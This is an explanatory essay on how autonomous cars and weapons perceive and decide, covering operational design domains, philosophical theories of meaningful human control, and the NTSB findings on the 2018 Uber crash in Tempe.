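# Perceptual and cognitive limits of autonomous machines on open roads and battlefields

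## How an autonomous machine perceives and decides, and what makes a setting open

An autonomous machine chooses and carries out actions from its own sensor readings, without a person approving each one. The best-known civilian example is the driverless taxi. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs such taxis in several American cities, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) draws on the miles they have driven with nobody at the wheel. The military counterpart is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Both kinds of machine have to act on morally important facts, such as whether a child is about to step off the kerb or a soldier is trying to surrender.

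The usual vocabulary for road vehicles comes from J3016, a document of the engineering standards body SAE International. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the main definitions from J3016. An automated driving system, a term J3016 reserves for its Levels 3 to 5, is the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. At Level 3, a person behind the wheel must take over when the system prompts them. A Level 4 system needs no such person as long as it stays within stated conditions, and a Level 5 system would not be limited to such conditions.

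### One scene, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman stands at the kerb at dusk, holding a bicycle by the handlebars, as a driverless car approaches at 40 miles per hour. In the next few seconds she may wheel the bicycle across the road, mount it and ride along the gutter, or stay put. In the classical design, separate software modules deal with her in turn, each passing its result to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this design module by module.

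The car first senses its surroundings with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses to capture the shape of the scene in three dimensions, while cameras record colour and lettering. Radar measures speed and, according to Waymo, still works in heavy rain, fog or dust that a camera cannot see through. A parked van between the car and the woman can block all three sensors, and no later stage can recover the missing information. As Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". Meanwhile, the car compares its sensor readings with a stored map to work out its own position. If that position is wrong by a metre, the car can place the woman on the pavement when she is standing in the road.

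Next, the software has to detect objects by separating their points and pixels from the background. How well it does this depends a good deal on the viewing angle. In *The IMPTC Dataset* (2023), a study of road users recorded by fixed roadside sensors, detection rates for bicycles seen from the side and from the front differed by about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tracking the person and the bicycle together raised tracking accuracy for cyclists from 32.5% to 97.6%. This score falls with every missed object, false object and swapped identity. These detectors are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current cars, but a bicycle still looks narrow when seen end-on.

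Once the software has detected an object, it attaches a label such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "vehicle". A woman holding a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist. In a small test with stationary lidar, reported in *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), the classifier correctly labelled 47 of 48 road users. It mislabelled a cyclist who was riding straight at the sensor and so appeared only as wide as a pedestrian. Labels could also change during tracking, while the estimate of an object's size was still growing. The paper suggests giving more weight to the label that best fits the object's whole history.

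That history comes from tracking, which links detections from successive moments into one object with a position, a speed and a past. If the link breaks, the system loses the object's past. *Early warning of pedestrians and cyclists* (2021), an experiment with a driver-assistance camera, reports that one pedestrian could appear as two or more because her path was recorded in pieces. The camera also had difficulty locating a pedestrian while the car was moving, and its estimate settled only as the car drew close. If a program starts a new history each time an object's label changes, it treats a woman who has been walking for three seconds as an object that has just appeared and has no particular direction.

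Prediction then extends the track a few seconds into the future, usually with a different model of movement for each label. The model for a cyclist follows a straight line or an arc, while the model for a pedestrian allows for stopping or turning on the spot. A wrong label can therefore produce a wrong forecast even when the measured position is exact. A correct label may still not be enough, because much of the evidence about what the woman will do next is in small cues, such as a glance over the shoulder or a foot on the pedal.

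The planning module uses these forecasts to choose a path and a speed. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn that planners may work from delayed or simplified summaries that discard information the sensors captured. If the planner receives only a box marked "pedestrian, speed zero", it cannot take the glance over the shoulder into account. The control module then turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. At 40 miles per hour the car covers about 18 metres a second, so losing a second to a flickering label or a broken track leaves about 18 metres less for braking.

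### Modular, end-to-end and vision-language designs

Engineers can debug, test and replace each part of the modular chain separately. But errors accumulate from one module to the next, as *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) observes, and each module has its own objective, so a detector can score well on a measure that has little to do with safe driving.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, defines end-to-end systems as single neural networks that map sensor observations to actions or planned trajectories. According to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), some skip separate perception and prediction steps, while others learn object detection or depth estimation alongside driving, which makes them easier to interpret. Guan and colleagues think the label has become overloaded, because many systems that bear it still contain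 maps, object lists or safety filters. On their account, the shared feature is that developers train the parts together towards the final driving behaviour.

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe that training in two phases. The network first learns to copy recorded human drivers. Developers then refine it on rare and simulated situations by reinforcement learning, with rewards for wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions. Copying alone gives the network few examples of rare situations. It also lets errors compound, because once the car strays from what an expert would have done, it ends up in situations that the recordings seldom contain.

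More recently, developers have added a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, so that general knowledge about the world can inform the driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company's own cars do this. A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their attributes. A slower one, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path, which a separate validation layer then checks. Waymo illustrates the use of the slower component with the example of a vehicle on fire, where the car should turn round or take another route even if the lanes beside the fire are physically clear.

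One reason not to let a vision-language model do all the driving is that, according to Waymo, such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* adds that they can miss objects or detect ones that are not there. It is also unclear whether their language ability affects how they drive. Guan and colleagues list the link between language and action among the field's open problems, and they distinguish models that drive better because of language from models that only answer questions about a scene.

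The companies disagree about how much of the task to give to a single network. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi favour one network from sensor to steering, while Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale on which it operates. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Understanding AI suggests that the designs may differ less than either camp admits. Brettin and colleagues note that an end-to-end model must still contain the capabilities of the modular chain in some implicit form, so the stages remain a fair description of the task. The difference still matters for explaining a crash, because a modular system can leave a record that it classified an object as "bicycle" at one moment and "unknown" at the next. A single network may leave no such readable record, and investigators then have to infer from the car's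 behaviour which capability was missing.

### Open and closed settings

A lift also moves people without a driver, and it can do so safely without understanding them. Its car runs on rails between known floors, the doors stay shut while it moves, and a sensor stops them from closing on an arm. Similarly, a factory robot works inside a fenced cell, and an interlock cuts its power when someone opens the gate. In both cases, the designers could list nearly everything the machine would meet, and walls or fences keep out the rest.

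An open environment, which engineers also call unstructured, is one where nobody can list in advance the kinds of people, objects and events that may appear. City streets are an example. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the space of possible driving scenarios "effectively unbounded". The industry calls this difficulty the long tail, meaning a great many situations that are each rare. Waymo, which has driven more driverless miles than almost any other company, says that finding every edge case is impossible.

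A setting is also open because the people in it respond to the machine. Pedestrians may step out when they notice a car slowing down, and may not bother to look if they have learnt that driverless taxis always stop. Waymo therefore regards replaying recorded traffic as an insufficient test, because the other drivers in a replay don't respond to what the car does. The company uses simulations in which they react. On a battlefield, an enemy who works out what a weapon's sensors are designed to detect will disguise himself accordingly.

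Some signals depend on context for their meaning. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision, whose gestures make sense only in light of the surrounding scene. The same raised palm can mean "stop", "thank you" or "taxi". A man walking towards a position with a rifle held above his head may be surrendering, but the rifle is easier to recognise than the intention to surrender.

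More data helps with some of these features more than others. Driving another hundred million miles will reveal many new kinds of events, but it will also change how people behave around the cars, making some of the earlier recordings out of date.

### The operational design domain

No developer can prepare a car for everything, so developers state where and when it may drive. J3016 calls this the operational design domain and defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". The definition, which Brettin and colleagues quote in full, mentions limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics. A driverless taxi's geographical limit is its service area, the mapped area where it is allowed to drive.

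Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), dated 14 August, gives the version of its operational design domain in force in California. Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz that received a California permit in June 2023, has a much narrower specification. The details below come from the announcement by the California DMV (2023) and Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT First Responder Interaction Plan*.

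| Condition | Waymo, California, 2026 | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, California, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways | Approved highways with two or more lanes each way and separated directions; no junctions, traffic lights or construction zones |
| Speed | All speed limits | Up to 40 miles per hour |
| Weather | All rain and fog; no driverless operation when snow or ice widely covers the road | No heavy rain, heavy fog or low temperatures |
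| Time | Day and night | Daylight |
| Outside the conditions | System brings the car to a minimal risk condition | System will not engage; the driver drives |

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) relays a report that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the revised S-Class.

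The Mercedes specification removes most of what makes a road open. Pedestrians and cyclists are rare on a divided highway, and there is little to interpret in a slow queue of cars. Waymo's specification restricts place and weather, but not who may be in the street or what they may be doing there. A car can therefore face all three features of an open environment at once while operating within its operational design domain.

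Limits of this sort also create a perceptual task, because the vehicle has to detect when its conditions no longer hold. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* lists this detection among the things a developer has to demonstrate. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could do it, using 2,320 images of 232 features such as road markings, signs and weather. The test left out pedestrians and vehicles because specialised detectors already handle them and still images are poorly suited to moving things. A check of this kind covers the state of the road but does not identify a man standing in it as a police officer.

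When a car cannot manage a situation, it may call for remote assistance, in which a person at a distance supplies information or advice without driving. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches a construction site outside its domain and proceeds with a remote operator's guidance. If the radio link fails halfway through, the car loses that guidance in a place its designers did not prepare it for, and stopping abruptly may cause a collision from behind. Brettin and colleagues therefore want the car's ability to reach a minimal risk condition to set the boundary of its domain, for remote operation as well.

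### Three kinds of failure

A machine can miss a morally important fact in three ways, which call for different remedies.

The machine may not detect an object at all. A van may hide the woman with the bicycle, the detector may miss her, or the data may arrive too late to use. Better sensors, another viewpoint or a lower speed would help.

The machine may detect something without grasping what it means, that is, without representing the relevant fact in a form that can affect what the machine does. It may record the woman's position to the centimetre but not represent that she is about to cross. Waymo's burning vehicle is another example if the software records only an obstacle and an empty lane beside it. Sharper lidar would not help in that case. The remedy is training, richer descriptions of the scene, or the kind of general knowledge that vision-language models contain.

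The machine may also recognize a fact but give it too little weight. It may correctly predict that the woman will probably step out, yet its planner holds speed because braking would delay the trip and make the ride less comfortable. The fault then lies in the planner's priorities, which people set, knowingly or not. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave the difficulty of "codifying human values" as a reason for abandoning modular code, according to Understanding AI. An end-to-end network gets its priorities from recorded drivers and from the rewards that developers choose. Nebot and Berrio Perez acknowledge that imitation tends to reproduce human biases as well as skill.

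One way to tell the three apart after an accident is to ask which single correction would have changed the outcome: a clearer view, a truer description of the scene, or a different ranking of what mattered. In a single network, the second and third can be very hard to separate, because the network may not store a fact separately from its response to it. An outside observer can still vary the facts and check whether the behaviour changes with them, as roughly required by what philosophers call the tracking condition. Separate lanes for vehicles and bounded zones for weapons are a different approach, meant to keep the machine from encountering the difficult facts.

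### The basic rules of war

For weapons, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, determines which facts an attacker must recognise and weigh. The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to attack only combatants and military objectives (*The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*). The rule of proportionality, recorded as customary law in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), forbids an attack when the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precaution requires commanders to take care to limit harm to civilians when preparing and carrying out an attack.

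Distinction requires more than telling uniforms from plain clothes. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes them in its account of lawful targets. Combatants gain protection when they are hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness). A person's status can therefore change within seconds while his clothes, weapon and position stay the same, so an autonomous weapon that detects and tracks him perfectly may still fail in the second way. Proportionality also requires weighing lives against military advantage, and the law provides no common unit for the two, so a weapon that had every fact right could still fail in the third way.

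## What it means for a machine to respond to a moral reason

A situational reason is a fact about the present scene that counts for or against an action, such as a ball rolling into the road. Some situational reasons are also moral reasons because they depend on what people owe to someone, as when a soldier's surrender is a reason not to shoot him. It is less obvious what it would take for a machine to respond to such a reason. Not firing when a soldier surrenders is not enough, because the weapon may have jammed.

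Much of the later discussion starts from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The paper examines the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. By 2018 the principle had wide support among scholars and policy-makers, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it required of an engineer or a commander. Putting a person in the process isn't enough to satisfy the principle, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has very little control.

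### Reason-responsiveness and Nozick's conditionals

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that someone is morally responsible for an action only if the process that led to it meets two conditions. First, it must be moderately reason-responsive, which means that it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and to act accordingly, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man may recognise that he ought to go out to help someone in the street but be unable to do so because of his phobia. Second, the process must be the person's own. This excludes brainwashing but includes methods that the person knowingly adopts, so someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result.

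Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a car or a weapon as part of the process through which people act. They then ask whether the whole process, including operators, software and interfaces, responds to reasons.

To define "responds" more precisely, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a woman watches Federer about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final, goes to make coffee, and comes back to see him serving at match point. She switches off, believing he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final between the same two men. The real match later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't know he has won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

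Nozick therefore requires a belief to vary with the facts. For a system that reports whether children are present at a target, this gives two conditionals:

- If no children were present, the system would not register any.
- If children were present, the system would register them.

Both conditionals concern what would happen in situations other than the actual one, so a record of correct answers can support them but not prove them. A detector that always reports "no children" is right every time at an empty target and satisfies the first conditional, but it fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require infallibility. Machine-learning systems work with probabilities, and someone has to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for the task.

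### Wolves, huskies and snow

A classifier can have an excellent record and still track the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an example from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin on explaining the predictions of classifiers. A program sorts photographs of wolves from those of huskies. Most of the wolves have snow behind them and the huskies do not, and the program responds to the snow. The example illustrates what tracking requires, but it is not evidence of how often classifiers in practical use go wrong in this way.

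In a hypothetical set of 200 photographs, 95 of the 100 wolves and 5 of the 100 huskies appear with snow. A program that answers "wolf" whenever it finds snow, and "husky" otherwise, labels 190 of the photographs correctly. Adding or removing snow in the background would change the program's answer, even if the animal stayed the same.

| Invented test set | Wolves correct | Huskies correct | Accuracy |
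|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 wolves and 5 of 100 huskies in snow | 95 | 95 | 95% |
| 95 of 100 wolves and all 100 huskies in snow | 95 | 0 | 47.5% |
| No animal in snow | 0 | 100 | 50% |

The program is the same in every row, and it labels an animal a wolf whenever there is snow. If *w* is the share of wolves in snow and *h* the share of huskies in snow, its accuracy with equal numbers of each is (*w* + 1 − *h*)/2, which depends only on the backgrounds. The program does not track wolves in Nozick's sense, because it would label a husky in snow a wolf and would miss a wolf on green ground.

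Testing the program on more photographs from the original collection would still show an accuracy of about 95%. Finding the fault requires changing the background while keeping the animal the same. A car could have a similar fault if it slowed outside a school between eight and nine in the morning only because its map marked those hours. It would behave well on nearly every school day, so people might not notice that it was responding to the time rather than to the children until an unusual day when the children came out at eleven.

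### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people. A commander would have different reasons for or against attacking if the figures at a target were young men carrying explosives rather than children, and the system's behaviour should differ accordingly. The relevant people may be designers, programmers or legislators rather than operators, as when a car obeys a traffic rule that its passenger would rather ignore.

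The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold him or her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although nobody intends any harm, the outcome does not properly trace back to anyone.

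On this account, a weapon that decides without supervision to attack in an unstructured environment fails the tracking condition. It cannot follow the reasoning about necessity, distinction and proportionality that the law requires of the people behind it, nor can it adjust to enough of the morally relevant facts. Even a weapon that could tell civilians from combatants would still have to tell civilians from "civilians apparently involved in armed resistance" as battlefield conditions keep changing. An open setting makes this worse, because the two conditionals have to hold across situations that nobody has listed, so developers cannot test them one by one.

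These are partly empirical claims about the robots of 2018. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open that later weapons could meet the condition if technology and institutions advance and the weapons are used only in suitable operations. They add that designers can change the surroundings so that hard cases do not arise, for example by giving automated vehicles separate lanes.

The legal scholar Roorda argued that NATO's targeting procedures could already keep people in sufficient control of autonomous weapons. On this view, the procedures ensure that a commander releases a weapon only where it will behave as intended, and a commander who ignores them is plainly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later agreed that control does not require a person to approve each attack, but they doubt that commanders can do what the argument assumes. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor,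 who lists what a general would have to consider beforehand, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon satisfies both conditions because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. They accept that human control can serve bad ends. But it follows that a weapon that cannot recognize civilians can satisfy the tracking condition if its user does not care about civilians, which is odd for a condition about moral reasons.

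### Motives or facts

The oddity comes from an ambiguity in the word "reason". A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, which many philosophers understand as a belief together with a desire. Veluwenkamp (2022) gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

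Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, develop the tracking condition for cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. They treat the reasons that such a car should track as intentions, plans, norms and values, and order them on a "proximity scale" by how closely they influence the car's behaviour. The intention to steer right is proximal, the plan to get home is more distal, and a law is more distal still. They sketch a rule that a car might follow, which is to respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one.

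Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the rule to two fictional drivers. Lucy is driving by hand in thick fog and heading straight for a wrecked car that she cannot see. Her car swerves because driving straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck with the automated mode on. He knows that he ought to stop and help but does not feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car overrides him and pulls over because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home. They do not recommend this particular car, and they treat the choice of which reasons to track as a moral question on which policy-makers may disagree.

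Veluwenkamp objects that intentions and plans are the wrong things to track. On theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, a drug addict lacks control because she cannot act on the facts that count in favour of stopping, such as the better life she would have. She does act on motivating reasons, including an irresistible desire for the drug, so she would be in control if responding to such reasons were enough. A machine that responded only to its users' intentions would likewise carry out their mistakes.

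In Lucy's case both views support the swerve, one because of her plan and the other because there is a wreck in the road. The views differ when no plan or rule covers the relevant fact. Suppose John lived in a country with no duty to rescue and nobody else had planned for such a case. A car that tracked only intentions and norms would have no basis for stopping, although the injured people would still be a normative reason to stop. The views also differ on the commander. If the tracking condition concerns normative reasons, his weapon fails it, because the presence of civilians counts against the attack whatever he wants.

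Veluwenkamp's reading is better for judging whether a machine has missed a morally important fact. It is harder to design from, because someone still has to decide which facts count and how much, and designers will often have to rely on laws and people's stated plans. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, published a few months before Veluwenkamp's paper, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) write of intentions and goals, and add that intentions should count for their relevance to a moral evaluation of what the system does.

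Tracking normative reasons also creates a problem for the original theory. Some of its proponents had used tracking to identify who is responsible for a machine, on the principle that the people whose reasons it follows control it. Motives can serve this purpose because they belong to particular people, but facts may not be able to. According to classical utilitarianism, a fact that gives one person a moral reason gives everyone else in the same circumstances the same reason. On this view, a child in the road is as much a reason for the car's designer as for its operator, so the car's response to her cannot show which of them is responsible.

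Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses to this problem. Defenders of the theory can deny that all moral reasons are shared in this way, which means rejecting many versions of consequentialism. They can go back to motives, but then they lose the support of the theories of individual responsibility. Or they can let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible, which he finds most plausible. Whether a car responds to a child would then be a separate question from who is responsible if it does not.

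### Acting for a reason and acting in line with one

In the discussion so far, people have the moral reasons, and the machine only has to behave in a way that fits them. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that this is not enough for a weapon that decides whom to kill. They wanted objections to such weapons that would hold however good the technology became.

Their first objection is that machines cannot exercise moral judgement. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a blog post that examines the argument, sets it out roughly as follows:

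1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his co-authors focus on the second premise. They draw on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would sometimes seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement always depends on the particular case rather than on general principles. Other philosophers accept principles but point out that applying them takes judgement. The rule of proportionality, for example, gives no measure of what is excessive.

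The first premise is the weaker one. As Philosophical Disquisitions points out, a machine can infer its own principles from a large set of examples without a programmer writing them down. End-to-end driving networks already learn much of driving this way. But learning from examples does not guarantee good judgement. A network may learn to respond to the snow, and engineers will find that error harder to detect than a bad rule in a written list.

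The blog also describes both premises as too uncertain to support a claim about what machines could ever do. Purves and his co-authors accept that they may be mistaken, but reply that if they are right, no future advance will change the conclusion. They hoped to find an objection to weapons that would not apply equally to driverless cars. Even if their premises are true, this argument may not provide one, because a car on an open street will also meet cases that no list of principles covers.

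In their second objection, Purves and his co-authors grant that a weapon might make decisions as good as a person's, but hold that it would still not act for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who cannot appreciate moral reasons, and argue that an army should be uneasy about sending him to war even if his conduct is faultless. The objection draws on the idea in just war theory that combatants need the right intentions as well as the right conduct. They regard it as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that large enough benefits could outweigh. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument as unsound.

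One reply accepts that the machines lack moral agency but denies that this matters. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that the autonomous weapons of the near future do not choose their own principles and "inherit their goals from us". On this view, they can malfunction or make mistakes but cannot commit war crimes, and responsibility belongs to the whole system of people and machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold a similar view but are much less confident that the people in the system will be able to exercise that responsibility.

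Another reply questions the assumption, common among sceptics, that a moral agent must be conscious, in the sense of having subjective experiences such as the feeling of pain. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that acting for a reason takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these need not involve any feeling. For example, someone can want a marker for writing on a whiteboard without any particular sensation of wanting it. Moral agency also requires moral concepts, which toddlers lack even though they can act. Having these concepts plausibly includes being able to tell moral norms from conventions. Semler does not claim that existing AI systems have them, so the argument concerns what is possible and does not imply that today's cars or weapons are moral agents.

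A man trying to surrender needs, above all, a weapon that would hold its fire when he does. An observer can test for that without deciding whether the weapon has a mind. The philosophical dispute bears instead on whether a state may use such a weapon at all, even one that passes the test.

### Doing better than people do

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a robotic weapon only has to follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers, who frequently violate them. His evidence includes a US Army mental health survey of soldiers returning from Iraq, which found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. Machines also do not become tired or angry. If a weapon would comply with the law more often than soldiers, using soldiers instead would mean accepting wrongful deaths that the weapon could have prevented. The same reasoning supports driverless cars if they cause fewer deaths than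 human drivers.

Purves and his co-authors concede part of this. They distinguish mistakes of moral judgement from empirical mistakes, such as failing to detect a relevant fact, and practical mistakes, such as reacting too late. Machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions gives an invented example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement selects the wrong target 20% of the time, while a weapon with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would make 200 wrongful attacks and the weapon 50. It is hard to see how the quality of the soldier's reasons could justify the additional 150.

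But an average can hide a failure of tracking, as it did with the huskies. To extend the invented example, suppose that the target is trying to surrender in 50 of the 1,000 attacks, and that the weapon gets all 50 wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is still 5%. If the soldier is equally likely to err in every kind of case, he wrongly attacks only 10 of the 50. The weapon makes a quarter as many mistakes overall but is five times as dangerous to anyone who surrenders. If the enemy's morale collapses and 300 of every 1,000 targets try to surrender, the weapon's error rate rises to 30%, while the soldier's stays at 20%.

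Arkin's comparison therefore needs figures for each kind of morally important case, under the conditions in which the machine will operate. It also depends on which people serve as the standard. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a car could do better than that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. In war, the law sets its own standard. It prohibits attacking someone who has surrendered, however often soldiers have broken that rule.

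## Two collisions with pedestrians: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) reported that she was crossing outside a crosswalk. Five years later, a driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Investigators have published detailed accounts of what the software in each car registered, and when.

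This account of the Tempe crash comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The software could drive only on routes that Uber had mapped, and Uber's cars had driven this one about 50,000 times. The road was dry and lit, and Uber allowed testing at night and at up to 45 miles per hour. The crash therefore happened inside the car's operational design domain.

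### Tempe: from detection to impact

Uber's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go from its past positions and from a typical goal for that label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and started again.

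The software didn't assign pedestrians a goal either, unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only from the person's measured velocity, and only if the label "pedestrian" stayed the same from one moment to the next. It never gave Herzberg that label, and the table shows the labels it used instead. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds are from the NTSB, and the others are estimates based on the car's logged speeds.

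| Seconds before impact | Distance left (metres) | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 100 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 70 to 50 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 50 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
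| 1.5 | 28 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 22 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 4 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right the whole time. Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to build up some history, the goal attached to that label meant the software treated her as a vehicle or cyclist travelling along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

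The car had plenty of room to stop when it first detected Herzberg. Braking distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. Police found that the Volvo could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared, so from 44 miles per hour (19.8 metres per second) it needed about 22 metres to stop. The radar detected her at 107 metres (350 feet), almost five times that distance. Uber's software normally braked more gently, at no more than 7 metres per second squared and with a limit on how fast the braking could build up. Stopping within those limits would have taken about 41 metres, and the car was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle.

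The crash resulted from a failure in the software, not in the sensors or brakes. The software had detected something, but until the last 1.2 seconds it did not represent it as a person crossing into the car's path.

At that point the software did predict a collision, but it did not brake immediately. Avoiding Herzberg now required harder braking than the software's limits allowed, and Uber had designed the system to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, although no alarm prompted her to do so. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The car covered about 19 metres during the pause. By then a collision was unavoidable, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact, so the software sounded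 an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

In this second error, the software had detected the danger, but Uber's engineers had given it less weight than the risk of braking unnecessarily. The car was about 22 metres from her when the pause began, and a stop at full braking force from that speed takes about 21 metres. Brakes take time to reach full force, so even with immediate braking the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

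A competent driver would have expected Herzberg, partway across the road with a bicycle at her side, to keep crossing, without needing to decide whether she counted as a pedestrian or a cyclist. Four nights later, police put an officer in dark clothing on the same stretch with a bicycle, and a colleague driving the Volvo could see her from 194 metres before the point of impact. The driver knew what to look for and was travelling at 5 miles per hour, so this is a generous estimate of how far away Herzberg would have been visible to an ordinary driver. The NTSB estimates more cautiously that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

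### The operator and the missing safeguards

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system.

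It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The report also cites research consistently showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. The same problem affects partly automated cars on sale to the public.

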